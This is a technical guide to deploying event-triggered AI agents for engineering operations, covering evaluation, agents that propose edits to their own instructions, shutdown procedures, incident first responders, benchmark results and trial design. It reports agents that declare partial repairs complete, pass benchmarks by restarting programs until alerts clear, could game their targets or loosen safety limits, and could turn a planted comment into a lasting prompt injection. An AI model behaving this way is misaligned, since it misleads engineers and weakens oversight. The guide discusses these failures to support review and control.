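The team also needs recent alerts, because old ones can't show that the live system has changed. Google tests its agents every night on a rolling set of recent incidents. Comparing scores on the two sets helps locate a problem. If the score on the old alerts falls, something about the agent has changed, such as its model, tools or instructions. If that score holds while the score on recent alerts falls, the system has probably changed. With 50 alerts, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the team should read the alerts the agent newly gets wrong before reacting to a small drop.

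Naming an exact model in the settings prevents some surprises, but not every product allows it. GitHub chooses the model for Copilot code review automatically and doesn't disclose which one it used, so a team might notice that the model has changed only when the results differ.

### Agents that propose changes to their own instructions

Khelifi and colleagues found that instructions need regular edits. An agent drafts these edits in Microsoft's azure-dev project, as one does in dotnet/runtime. Every week, it reads the comments on merged pull requests and turns recurring requests into proposed rules for the repository's Copilot instructions. In August 2026 it examined 49 pull requests, and its proposed rules included one requiring code to remove credentials from web addresses before logging them. Repository settings stopped the agent from opening a pull request, so it saved the proposal as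 a branch and an issue. A maintainer refined the rules and merged them.

A second agent at GitHub checks the workflows that the first one flags, looking for waste and suggesting fixes. After one such fix, the cost of issue triage fell by 62% across 109 runs, mainly because ordinary code now fetches the issue's details before the agent starts.

A person should review every proposal like this. An agent that learns from comments can turn a stranger's comment into a lasting rule, which would make a prompt injection permanent. An agent with a target may also meet it the easy way. For example, if its job is to reduce rejected pull requests, it could propose that agents attempt only trivial ones.

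Changes to permissions need the most care. GitHub ended the 64-turn loop by expanding the list of commands the agent could run. That was correct, but an agent whose job is to reduce blocked commands could also suggest loosening a limit that exists for safety. Reviewers should review changes to permissions separately from changes to wording, and replay the old alerts with the new instructions before they merge anything. The agent that drafts a change shouldn't be able to approve it.

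### Who owns the agent and how to stop it

The owner named in the workflow file should be one person, with a deputy for holidays. The owner receives the cost warnings, reads a weekly sample of runs, approves changes to the instructions and decides whether to keep the agent running. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the agent should stop.

The people on call need to be able to stop it at once, which takes several steps:

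1. Disable the trigger so that no new runs start.
2. Cancel the runs in progress and clear the queue.
3. Revoke the agent's access token.
4. Send its events to a person.
5. Mark its open drafts so that nobody merges them by accident.

Google has an emergency control that its engineers call the "Red Button". It can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw the agents' right to act without approval.

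GitHub's *Ephemerals* describes a single operation that disables every agent workflow in a repository. Only administrators and maintainers can use it, so the engineer on call may not have the right role. GitHub also creates the operation only if the repository uses certain features, such as expiry dates on the agent's issues or pull requests. A team without it has to disable each workflow by hand, and could discover this only in an emergency. Practising a shutdown every few months would reveal both problems.

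Someone then has to do the agent's job. *AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser, lists a defined backup, automated or manual, among Google's requirements for such agents. In the longer paper they wrote with Papapanagiotou and Meshenberg, they call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't scale. That may suit Google, which has other automation to fall back on. A small team whose only backup is an engineer should have that engineer handle a few alerts each month to stay in practice.

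### When to remove it

The owner should remove the agent when its monthly value has been negative for two or three months and a change to the instructions hasn't helped. The owner should also remove it if people no longer read its output, the events it handles have become rare, or a script can now do the whole job.

An agent with an expiry date stops running unless its owner makes a case for keeping it. GitHub's `stop-after` setting disables a workflow's trigger at a chosen time, for example 90 days after setup, and lets any current run finish. Regenerating the workflow doesn't extend the date unless someone asks for that. The team needs a reminder a week before the date, or it may take a lack of output from the agent as a sign that nothing is wrong.

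Besides deleting the workflow file, a team retiring an agent should remove the webhook, revoke the agent's credentials, close or take over its open pull requests, turn off any monitors that exist only to start it, and tell the people who relied on its reports. Whoever deletes the file should write in the commit message whether the agent's job ended, moved or failed, so that the next person who suggests an agent for that job knows what happened.

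## Using the agent as first responder to incidents

An incident is a fault that someone has to deal with now, such as a service that returns errors or a CI system that has stopped running tests. Incidents suit event-triggered agents better than most jobs do, because a monitor already produces a signal that can start the agent and delay is expensive. *PRAXIS* (Cui, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) puts the average cost of an unresolved cloud incident at over $2 million an hour, though a broken test system at a small company costs far less.

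Early in an incident, a responder mostly reads logs, measurements and recent changes to find out what went wrong. An agent that only reads can't break the service any further, but it can mislead the people repairing it.

### Anthropic's first responder for CI failures

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by CI engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes an agent that has been the first responder to the company's CI failures for several months. The agent runs on Claude Tag, the product that puts Claude in a team's Slack channels, and has its own service account with access to the CI team's monitoring, logs and code.

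Fixed-rule monitors detect incidents, and Claude reads every relevant alert in the channels it watches. During the first days of a new service, Claude also studies the data and suggests better limits.

Claude uses a file called oncall.md to decide which alerts can wait until morning. In Malhotra's example, Claude pages the engineer on duty if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known release window, and otherwise makes a note. A script could apply that rule and leave Claude the alerts that need judgment.

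Once an incident is open, one agent coordinates the investigation and starts several subagents with narrower assignments. The subagents check different sources at the same time, including Grafana, the log store, GitHub, PagerDuty, other Slack channels and Kubernetes, the system that runs the company's software across many servers. The coordinator combines their findings into a situation report. Written procedures for each class of bug guide the search. Malhotra produced one 617-line procedure by working through a real incident with Claude and then having Claude write down the steps.

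Claude also keeps a log called lessons.md, which records the cause of each resolved incident, the fix and anything worth remembering. Claude starts every new investigation by reading this file, and patterns that recur often enough go into the written procedures. One entry records a mistake by Malhotra, who assumed something from a configuration file before checking the measurements. Claude adds entries automatically, and Malhotra doesn't mention anyone reviewing them, so a wrong cause could become the first hypothesis in the next incident.

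The most common repair is a pull request that the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. Claude then checks the measurements to see whether it worked. A separate agent controls feature flags, which are switches that turn code on or off without a new release. It rolls out new features gradually and can scale them back if problems appear. Unlike the first responder, it acts with Malhotra's own permissions.

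Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In the fastest cases, it identifies the root cause in that first analysis within 4 minutes. But Malhotra doesn't say how many incidents there were or how long engineers used to take, so we can't tell how much faster the new arrangement is. Malhotra also gives no error rate, saying only that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time. Anthropic sells Claude Tag, and the article includes instructions for setting it up.

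In the article's opening example, a person started the agent. At 10 p.m. a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running, and Malhotra asked Claude to look. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning, and that it was safe to turn the flag off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. The 14-minute median may include other cases that a person started, because anyone at Anthropic can open an incident by hand.

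### Results from other companies

Google has better evidence. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a feature that gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and some steps to verify it. In an A/B test, which compares similar cases with and without a feature, Google found that the hypothesis cut the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10%, or six minutes for an incident that would have taken an hour to mitigate. The gain is modest but believable, and if the test counted every incident that received a hypothesis, the 10% already includes time lost to wrong ones.

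Google reports a much larger reduction, about 44%, for dashboards that gather the relevant evidence for each incident. That figure covers only "supported incidents", which may be easier to investigate than others, and the paper doesn't explain how the comparison was made.

Google's AI Operator is the closest to a complete first responder. It investigates an alert, chooses a repair, waits to see whether the alert clears and tries again if it doesn't. It has run on thousands of incidents, but Google's paper doesn't report its success rate.

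AWS, Microsoft, Cognition and Honeycomb all sell agents for this work. Cognition's *Introducing Auto-Triage* (2026) describes how an alert can start Devin, the company's coding agent, which investigates and may open a pull request. Its evidence is a quotation from an engineer at Modal, a cloud computing company, who likes waking up to finished investigations.

| Deployment | Sample | Measure | Comparison |
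|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CI agent | Not given | Median of 14 minutes to a first analysis | None |
| Google's incident hypothesis | Not given | Mean time to mitigate down 10% | A/B test |
| Google's dashboards | Supported incidents, number not given | Mean time to mitigate down about 44% | Not explained |
| Google's AI Operator | Thousands of incidents | No success rate | None |
| Cognition's Devin at Modal | One customer | A favourable quotation | None |

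Only the first two measures of time to mitigate in this table reflect how long an outage lasts. A fast first analysis doesn't help much if the engineer then spends half an hour finding out it was wrong.

### How well agents diagnose test faults

Independent tests can measure accuracy because the researchers know the cause of each fault. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) found that agents resolved only 11.4% of incident scenarios, but that result is now out of date. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) uses the same dataset to test diagnosis alone. It gives a model saved records from 59 incidents and asks which components caused each one. A model that misses any true cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming both true causes and one false one scores 67%.

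On Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, the best score was 47% in May 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview at 55.6%. When the benchmark launched, longer investigations didn't produce better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that kept searching tended to add false causes, such as symptoms, to a correct answer.

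OpenRCA, another benchmark, requires a model to identify some combination of the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began. The records for one half-hour window come to about 2 GB, far more than a model can read at once. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) puts the strongest previously published results at 34% to 47% across the benchmark's three datasets. The system that achieved them had a knowledge base with rules for recognising faults, and without it scored only 10% to 16%.

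Gopal and Krishnan's own experiment also suggests local knowledge matters. They had a model write rules based on past failures in one deployment of an application, then tested those rules on a second deployment. The share of cases the agent solved rose from 14.1% to 35.9% with these rules, compared with 24.4% with rules the researchers had developed with an AI assistant. This supports the idea behind Anthropic's lessons file. But the model had the correct causes when it wrote the rules, so a team would need to confirm the cause of each old incident before learning from it.

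An agent can name the right cause of an incident without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) checks for that evidence. GPT-5 named the right cause without it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another. A benchmark that scores only accuracy would count these answers as correct, but an engineer would still have to do the missing investigation before acting on them.

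A team also shouldn't choose an agent from the overall ranking alone. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examined three families of benchmarks covering 11 systems, and its title indicates that a method that wins overall may not be the best for a particular system. Replaying the team's own past incidents is a better guide.

### How test faults differ from real ones

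Most tests are easier than a real outage. The agent is told that something is wrong, and OpenRCA even supplies the right half-hour to search. The fault is usually the only one, planted in a demonstration application where little else is happening. In a real outage, several things may look odd at once, and a colleague may be changing the system during the investigation.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such distractions using 90 test problems on a live system. It added brief, harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 72.6% of faults correctly without these disturbances and 62.6% with them. Every other combination of agent and model also got worse at diagnosis.

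The kind of fault mattered more. Without added disturbances, the three strongest combinations both diagnosed and repaired about 60% of the problems taken from older benchmarks. On kinds of failure new to SREGym, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, they did so only 15% to 28% of the time. Stronger models have since replaced those tested, but a team should still expect lower scores on faults unlike the usual examples.

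Some older tests were also easy to pass without understanding the fault. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs until the alert cleared. Other benchmarks create symptoms directly, for example by dropping network traffic, so the only real fix is to turn off the testing tool that causes them.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) avoids artificial faults by using incident reports from five real cloud systems. However, the models it tests work from descriptions written by people, so someone has already done part of the investigation.

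Tests can also understate how well agents would do in real use. An agent in a benchmark usually has no record of past outages, no written procedures from the team and nobody to ask. The gain from local rules in OpenRCA suggests that access to such knowledge could make a large difference.

### When a confident diagnosis is wrong

The first explanation posted in an incident channel can determine where everyone looks next. If an agent blames the latest release when the cause is a failing disk, one engineer may start to undo the release while another reads its code, and nobody checks the disk. The risk is greatest when the agent's report is well written and its only reader is a tired engineer on duty alone at night.

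The agents tested in SREGym treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for, even when it was a harmless disturbance. Some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit their first diagnosis. When a disk intermittently returned errors, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested checking the disk.

A simple calculation shows how accurate the diagnoses need to be. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves *S* minutes, a wrong one wastes *L* minutes, and the agent is right with probability *p*. Posting its diagnosis saves time on average only if

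**p > L / (S + L)**

If a correct diagnosis saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30, the agent has to be right more than 60% of the time to save time overall. Claude Code's 72.6% in the quiet version of SREGym would be comfortably above that threshold, but its 62.6% with disturbances would be only just above it. Besides making the agent more accurate, the team can make wrong diagnoses quicker to reject, so that each one wastes less time.

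Google's alert system posts evidence first. Within about two minutes, it gathers recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and links each finding to its source. It can suggest a cause, but it emphasises facts that the engineer can check. Datadog says its agent instead tests several hypotheses and investigates further only those that the evidence supports.

A first report should therefore include the strongest evidence against its diagnosis and one quick check that could rule that diagnosis out. For the 44 missing tests, the check might be whether they disappeared before or after someone turned on the flag. If the agent has no good explanation, it should report only what it has ruled out. An engineer can use that list, but disproving a guess may take longer than investigating from scratch.

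### Why a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair

An agent that finds the faulty service still has to choose the right repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps on 302 faults in a demonstration online shop. The strongest models, which could look up relevant information, identified the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. For example, a model might identify a service that can't find another service's network address and then propose a restart, which wouldn't fix the address fault.

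In SREGym, agents repaired 22% to 62% of faults after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct one. Sometimes a familiar remedy worked by luck, and sometimes the agent noticed that the fault was still there and tried something else. A cleared alert therefore doesn't confirm the diagnosis, and a team that records the diagnosis as confirmed could add a false lesson to its files.

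*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests repair more strictly. Agents had an hour to fix each of 20 faults in working applications. To pass, a repair had to restore the service under continuing traffic, survive a restart or the trigger recurring, preserve data and change only what the task allowed. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its attempts.

Agents usually began well, taking their first correct action a median of 3.3 minutes into the hour. In 1,638 of 2,967 attempts, they carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of the rest, the service hadn't recovered when the agent declared success, often because the fault had left behind a backlog or inconsistent records. In most of the others, the agent failed a safety check, for instance by setting a connection limit correctly and then raising it too far.

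Partial repairs were even more misleading. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the repair in 595 attempts. They declared 549 of them complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. More reasoning time barely helped. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark of database faults in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. They did not test human engineers in their own study.

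Repair is even harder when several faults are active at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults into each application over an hour, with around six active at a time. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes. A program that followed fixed rules, with no language model, came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults before they ended.

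Some agents made these simulated outages worse. With the model Kimi K2.5, four methods left users with 24% to 51% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same methods left users with 6% to 23% fewer. Each result averages runs on only three applications, so chance may explain part of the difference. The test also favours doing nothing, because it removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, while a real fault may last until someone repairs it. The results are still a good reason to measure the effect on users, since an agent can identify faults correctly and still take actions that harm the service.

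### Repairs an agent can make alone

The safest repairs return one small part of the system to a recent state that worked. Turning off a feature flag, for example, takes effect quickly, leaves the rest of the release in place and is easy to reverse if it doesn't help.

Undoing a whole release is riskier, especially when AI tools help a company release code quickly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that dozens of changes may have followed the faulty one, so returning to the old version could also remove a security fix. They therefore recommend feature flags and similar settings.

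The limits below are suggestions for a team that already has a long record of correct proposals from its agent.

| Repair | When the agent could act alone | When a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off a feature flag | The fault began just after someone turned it on, and its owner has marked it as safe to turn off | The new code has saved data that the old code can't read |
| Restart one copy of a service | The other copies are healthy, and this one holds no unsaved data | The fault returns after one restart |
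| Add servers | Traffic has risen, and the total stays below a fixed ceiling | Errors have risen without more traffic |
| Move traffic to another site | Code has confirmed that the other site has room | Traffic is near its daily peak |
| Undo a release | It contains one change, which didn't alter the database | Other changes have followed it |
| Delete data, clear a queue or widen permissions | Never | Always |

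Even a restart can erase the evidence of what went wrong, so the agent should save the logs and the state of the program first. It should also make one change at a time, so that people can tell which one helped.

Google separates the agent that chooses a repair from the system that carries it out. Before acting, the second system simulates the repair, confirms that there is an open incident and checks for other repairs in progress. If the risk is unusually high, it asks a person for approval, even for an action the agent could normally take alone. AI Operator repairs minor incidents by itself but needs approval for critical operations. Google also forbids agents from using their developers' standing access, so Malhotra's feature-flag agent would break Google's rules.

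For the invoicing service, a team could allow one automatic repair. If errors begin within five minutes of someone turning on a feature flag, and the flag's owner has marked it as safe to turn off, code turns it off and pages the on-call engineer at the same time. The code checks the error rate after ten minutes of normal traffic and doesn't try a second repair. None of this requires a language model. The agent is more useful when the timing fits more than one flag changed that morning. It can compare the failing requests with the code behind each flag and recommend which one to turn off, but the engineer decides whether to do it.

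## Testing whether a trigger beats a human prompt

The monthly balance compared a triggered agent with one that people start by hand, but it assumed that those people pick exactly the right alerts. A fair test would measure how well they pick. It would split similar alerts into two groups and use the same agent for both, with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions. Each alert in the first group would start the agent at once. In the second group, the agent would run only if a person decided to start it.

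Nobody appears to have published such a test for agents in engineering operations. *GHAgentCI* suggests a related comparison for future research, between how reviewers treat pull requests from agents started in CI and how they treat those from agents that developers use interactively. No study seems to have taken up the idea since the paper came out in November 2026. Researchers would first have to find out what started each agent, which a pull request may not show.

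### Three effects that published accounts mix together

A company that adopts a triggered agent may change three things at once: it starts using an agent, the agent starts sooner, and the agent gets a narrower task. Ramp's before-and-after result combines the effects of the earlier start and the narrower task, and Anthropic's response times have no comparison.

Even a planned before-and-after study cannot easily separate these effects. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed eight on-call engineers through two eight-week phases. The engineers used their normal pagers, chat and written procedures in the first phase, and an agent joined every incident in the second. Better results in the second phase could come from the agent itself, its immediate start or a quieter two months.

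A team that introduces an agent and a trigger on the same day could credit the trigger with a gain that came from having an agent at all. That gain can be large. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a trial that randomly gave an agent to some of 162 administrators who manage access to company systems. The agent improved accuracy by 48% and cut the time to complete tasks by 43%. Microsoft, which sells the agent, ran the trial.

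Meta has the clearest evidence on starting an agent sooner. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in the company's infrastructure. Meta added more sensitive alerts that start the agent before a problem is serious enough to open an incident for people. In matched incidents with the same agent configuration, the investigation that started earlier produced output first in 95% of cases, by a median of about half an hour. In 40% of cases, its output was ready before the later investigation began.

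However, this comparison is between two events rather than an event and a person. It measures when the output was available but not whether it was correct, and the agent found the exact cause in only 45% of scored investigations. More sensitive alerts also start runs for problems that never become incidents.

The material the agent has to work with may matter more than the half hour. Where Meta's teams had written diagnostic procedures for their own systems, incidents with the agent's help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation than those without it. Elsewhere the reduction was 0–10%. The incidents and staffing may have differed too, so this doesn't prove that the procedures made the difference. A person's prompt can also narrow the task, for example by asking whether this morning's configuration change caused the errors. A test that gave the triggered agent a full alert and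 the prompted agent one vague sentence would mostly measure the difference in wording.

A trial can separate such effects by adding a group. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. For the second group, the emails that the agent had labeled malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know that an agent had set the order. The third group saw the same order along with the agent's verdicts and reasons.

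The third group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the first. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts skip every email it considers harmless. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the third group found 3.1 times as many per minute. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the verdicts and explanations. The agent had already done its work in both groups that used it, so the trial can't show whether a person should start it.

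### Automatic and requested code review

The closest direct comparison comes from code review. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied AI review tools that run on GitHub either automatically or when someone asks, for instance by adding a label. It measured how often specific, actionable comments led to code changes.

| Review tool | Automatic comments that led to changes | Requested comments that led to changes |
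|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 6.8% of 1,595 | 12.8% of 86 |
| code-review-gpt | 0.5% of 602 | 22.2% of 18 |
| CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer | 25.7% of 534 | No comments |
| ai-codereviewer | 7.1% of 155 | No comments |
| All four | 9.0% of 2,886 | 14.4% of 104 |

The overall difference could be due to chance, but the differences within the first two tools were statistically significant. CodeRabbit's tool raises the automatic average because it had the best results and no requested comments. Without the two tools that had no requested comments, the rates are about 5% for automatic comments and 14% for requested ones.

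This is weak evidence for human prompts, though. The 22.2% represents four comments. People may also request reviews when they already suspect a problem, which would make the comments more useful regardless of what started the tool. Sun and colleagues counted a review as requested if its workflow contained an "if" condition, so they could have included workflows that only used the condition to skip some pull requests. The tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, which are now very old.

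A rate per comment also leaves out volume. An automatic reviewer that posts 100 comments, nine of them useful, gives developers more useful comments than a reviewer run on request that posts 20, three of them useful. But developers also have to read 91 useless comments instead of 17.

Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, had ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, review one pull request with an automatic AI summary and another with an assistant that answered only when asked. Most preferred the automatic version, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Some preferred to ask when they knew the code well, and one worried that the AI's list of faults would draw attention away from faults not on it. The study collected opinions and did not compare how many faults were caught with each method.

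### Assistants that speak first

Researchers have run more careful tests on coding assistants that offer suggestions inside an editor. In a randomised study, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*Need Help?*, 2024) found that programmers completed 12–18% more tasks with an assistant that made unrequested suggestions than with an ordinary chat assistant. When suggestions came more often, programmers remained more productive, but the share who preferred the assistant fell by half.

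*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days. Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to code that the assistant offered unprompted and 101.4 seconds when they had asked for help. This difference may not reflect faster reading, because the timing covers only suggestions that developers accepted or copied. The unprompted suggestions were also more often ready-made changes, while requested help included more example code that developers had to adapt.

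Timing also mattered. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers that came just after they saved finished work, but dismissed 62% of those that came just after they declined an AI edit.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) comes closer to the right design. Each participant used one assistant that waited for prompts and two that acted unprompted, all with the same model and system prompt, in varying order. But in all these editor studies, a developer was already working on the code. No developer is working alongside an agent that starts at 2 a.m., so the productivity gain and the annoyance may not carry over.

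### Why merge rates can't settle it

Merge rates are easier to find, but they mostly compare agents with people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that projects merged 76.8% of 31,268 closed pull requests from agents and 82.8% of 6,135 from people. It lists task choice as one possible cause of the gap.

That choice can reverse a result. In the following invented example, each agent opens 100 pull requests.

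| | Triggered agent | Prompted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency updates merged | 76 of 80 (95%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Bug fixes merged | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All merged | 86% | 68% |

The prompted agent does better at both jobs but looks much worse overall because it gets the hard job more often. Real triggered agents probably look better than they are for the same reason, since teams tend to automate routine work first. Fixed-rule bots had already reached high merge rates on easy work. The nf-core community, for example, merged nearly all of Renovate's dependency updates.

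The mix of projects can have the same effect. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* found that pull requests from undisclosed agents had a merge rate 8.5 percentage points higher than people's overall, but 4.0 points lower within the same repository. The agents' overall lead apparently came from working more in projects that accept most changes.

Merge rates also depend on who has permission to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared fixes for slow software and found that projects merged 40% of agents' fixes and 79% of people's. Among fixes that someone other than the author had approved, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 94%. Much of the gap came from people who merged their own work without approval. The Airbyte project, for example, merged 152 of 162 pull requests from people, although another person had approved only 17.

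A developer who prompts an agent may merge the result immediately, while a triggered agent's pull request waits for someone to decide to review it. The prompted agent could then have a higher merge rate even if the code is identical.

A merge doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the pull request closely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found no visible exchange of feedback or edits by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) found that one person usually oversees an agent's pull request, so a merge often reflects a single opinion.

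Review delays before the merge and reversals after it are more informative. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which used data up to July 2025, found that projects later undid 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people's pull requests. It also found that Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. A wait that long would outweigh the half hour Meta gained by starting its agent sooner.

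Finally, merge rates ignore runs that produce no pull request. An agent that handles 400 alerts and opens ten pull requests, nine of which are merged, has a merge rate of 90% but has fixed something for only nine alerts. Researchers could count the runs without pull requests using *GH-AWTrace*, because it records the event behind each run. Schedules account for 44.9% of its non-empty logs, and the trigger that people and programs use to start a workflow on demand accounts for 8.2%. But people choose which tasks to start by hand, so the two groups' tasks would again be unequal. The retention figures for CI agents don't allow the comparison either, because they have no prompted group.

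### One prompt for many repositories

Spotify uses a third arrangement for migrations, which are changes that many pieces of software need at about the same time, such as moving to a newer version of a shared tool. An engineer writes one prompt, and Spotify's software runs an agent with that prompt in each affected repository and opens the pull requests. A person decides on the migration but doesn't have to start each run separately.

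Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* reports more than 1,500 merged pull requests from its agents and a time saving of 60–90% compared with writing the code by hand. Because that comparison is with hand-written code, it doesn't show whether the way an agent is started makes a difference. In its guide to writing prompts, Spotify says it had used Claude Code for about 50 migrations. It doesn't report how many pull requests its teams rejected, and it says it lacks structured ways to compare prompts or models, or to know whether a merged change solved the original problem.

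Scripts remain the better choice for simple changes, and since mid-2024 they have produced about half of Spotify's pull requests. But scripts get longer as they handle more exceptions, and the one that updates Java dependencies now has more than 20,000 lines. An agent is more useful when each repository needs the same result but a slightly different edit.

When one decision requires the same one-time change in many repositories, a single shared prompt works better than a trigger or a separate prompt for each repository. A trigger doesn't fit because no event marks when each repository needs the change, and separate prompts repeat the same work. Suppose the shared prompt takes eight hours to write and test, while each separate prompt would take ten minutes. The shared prompt saves time after 48 repositories, and with 300 it saves 42 hours.

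Reusing one prompt also spreads any mistake to all 300 repositories. Spotify found that agents given a reused prompt sometimes faced an impossible task, for example because a repository used an older version of the programming language. The prompt should therefore state when to do nothing, and the engineer should try it on a few very different repositories first. If new repositories keep arriving with the old code, an event trigger can handle them once the migration is finished.

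Spotify's employees can also start the same agent from Slack or GitHub for one-off tasks, so the company could compare the different ways of starting it. The article doesn't give separate results for each.

### A trial that a team could run

A team with a steady supply of alerts can run the missing comparison itself.

1. Choose alerts that engineers normally handle within the hour. Leave out any for which a delay could seriously hurt customers.
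2. Keep the agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions the same until the trial ends.
3. Have code assign each alert to a group at random as it fires, so that nobody can steer the promising ones.
4. In the immediate group, start the agent at once. In the waiting group, send the alert to the on-call engineer with a button that starts the agent with the same instructions and data.
5. Record every alert, including those for which nobody presses the button and those for which the agent crashes.
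6. Afterwards, have an engineer who doesn't know the group decide what the true cause was.
7. Compare the groups as the code assigned them, whatever happened next.

The last step prevents the team from leaving out alerts that should count, which is an easy mistake. If engineers ignore 100 alerts in the waiting group and the team drops those from the count, only the alerts that looked worth investigating remain, and human prompts seem more effective than they were. Dropping crashed runs would make the trigger seem more effective in the same way.

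The button sends the same prompt as the trigger, so the trial tests the effects of how the agent is started and which alerts the person chooses. But engineers who prompt an agent normally add a hint. Adding a third group in which engineers write their own prompts would measure the hint's effect, though the trial would need 50% more alerts.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Time to a correct diagnosis | Minutes from the alert until the on-call engineer records the true cause; "nothing is wrong" is correct for a false alert |
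| Reader minutes | All the time people spend scanning alerts, reading output and following wrong leads |
| False alarms | Reports that call for action when none is needed |
| Harm | Longer outages, damaging changes and real faults that someone dismissed |

In both groups, timing has to start at the alert. If it started when the agent did, the trial would leave out the delay that the trigger is supposed to remove. An alert that nobody diagnoses counts as a failure, not as missing data.

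Any gain should be weighed against the reading time it adds. Suppose starting the agent immediately raises the share of alerts correctly diagnosed within 30 minutes from 50% to 65%, but adds three minutes of reading per alert. Over 100 alerts, the team spends 300 more minutes reading and gets 15 more timely, correct diagnoses, an average of 20 extra minutes for each.

A trial's overall result can hide harm caused by the agent's mistakes. When the agent in Bono's trial wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts using it missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. A triggered agent that dismisses a real outage could mislead an engineer in the same way. Such cases may also be too rare to appear in a trial. Even if 167 alerts pass without harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1.8%, so someone should read every near miss.

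### How many alerts the trial needs

The number of alerts per group, *n*, depends on the difference that the team wants to detect:

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of alerts diagnosed correctly within 30 minutes in the waiting and immediate groups. Setting *z₁* to 1.96 gives a two-sided 5% level, so the trial has a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction if the two starts are equally good. Setting *z₂* to 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

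For a rise from 50% to 65%, the calculation is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15² ≈ 167**

The trial therefore needs 334 alerts in total, which the team with 400 alerts a month could collect in under four weeks if all of them qualified. Smaller gains take much longer to detect, since a rise from 50% to 60% needs about 385 alerts per group and a rise from 50% to 55% needs about 1,560. The team should set the number of alerts before the trial starts, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive well above 5%.

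### When alerts are related

The calculation assumes that each alert is a separate piece of evidence, but one fault often sets off several. In the earlier example, 60 copies of the invoicing service lost their database at once. If the team scored those alerts separately, one lucky diagnosis would count as 60 successes.

Randomly assigning alerts makes the benefit of an immediate start harder to detect. Half the alerts would start the agent, and its diagnosis would also help the engineer handling the other half. The two groups would then have similar results even if the immediate start had helped a great deal.

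The team should therefore combine related alerts into one fault, assign that fault to one group in the test and count it once. If each fault causes four alerts on average, 400 alerts a month represent 100 faults, and collecting 334 faults takes more than three months.

A team that still wants to count every alert has to allow for the overlap. With *m* alerts per fault and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the required number of alerts grows by a factor of:

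**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

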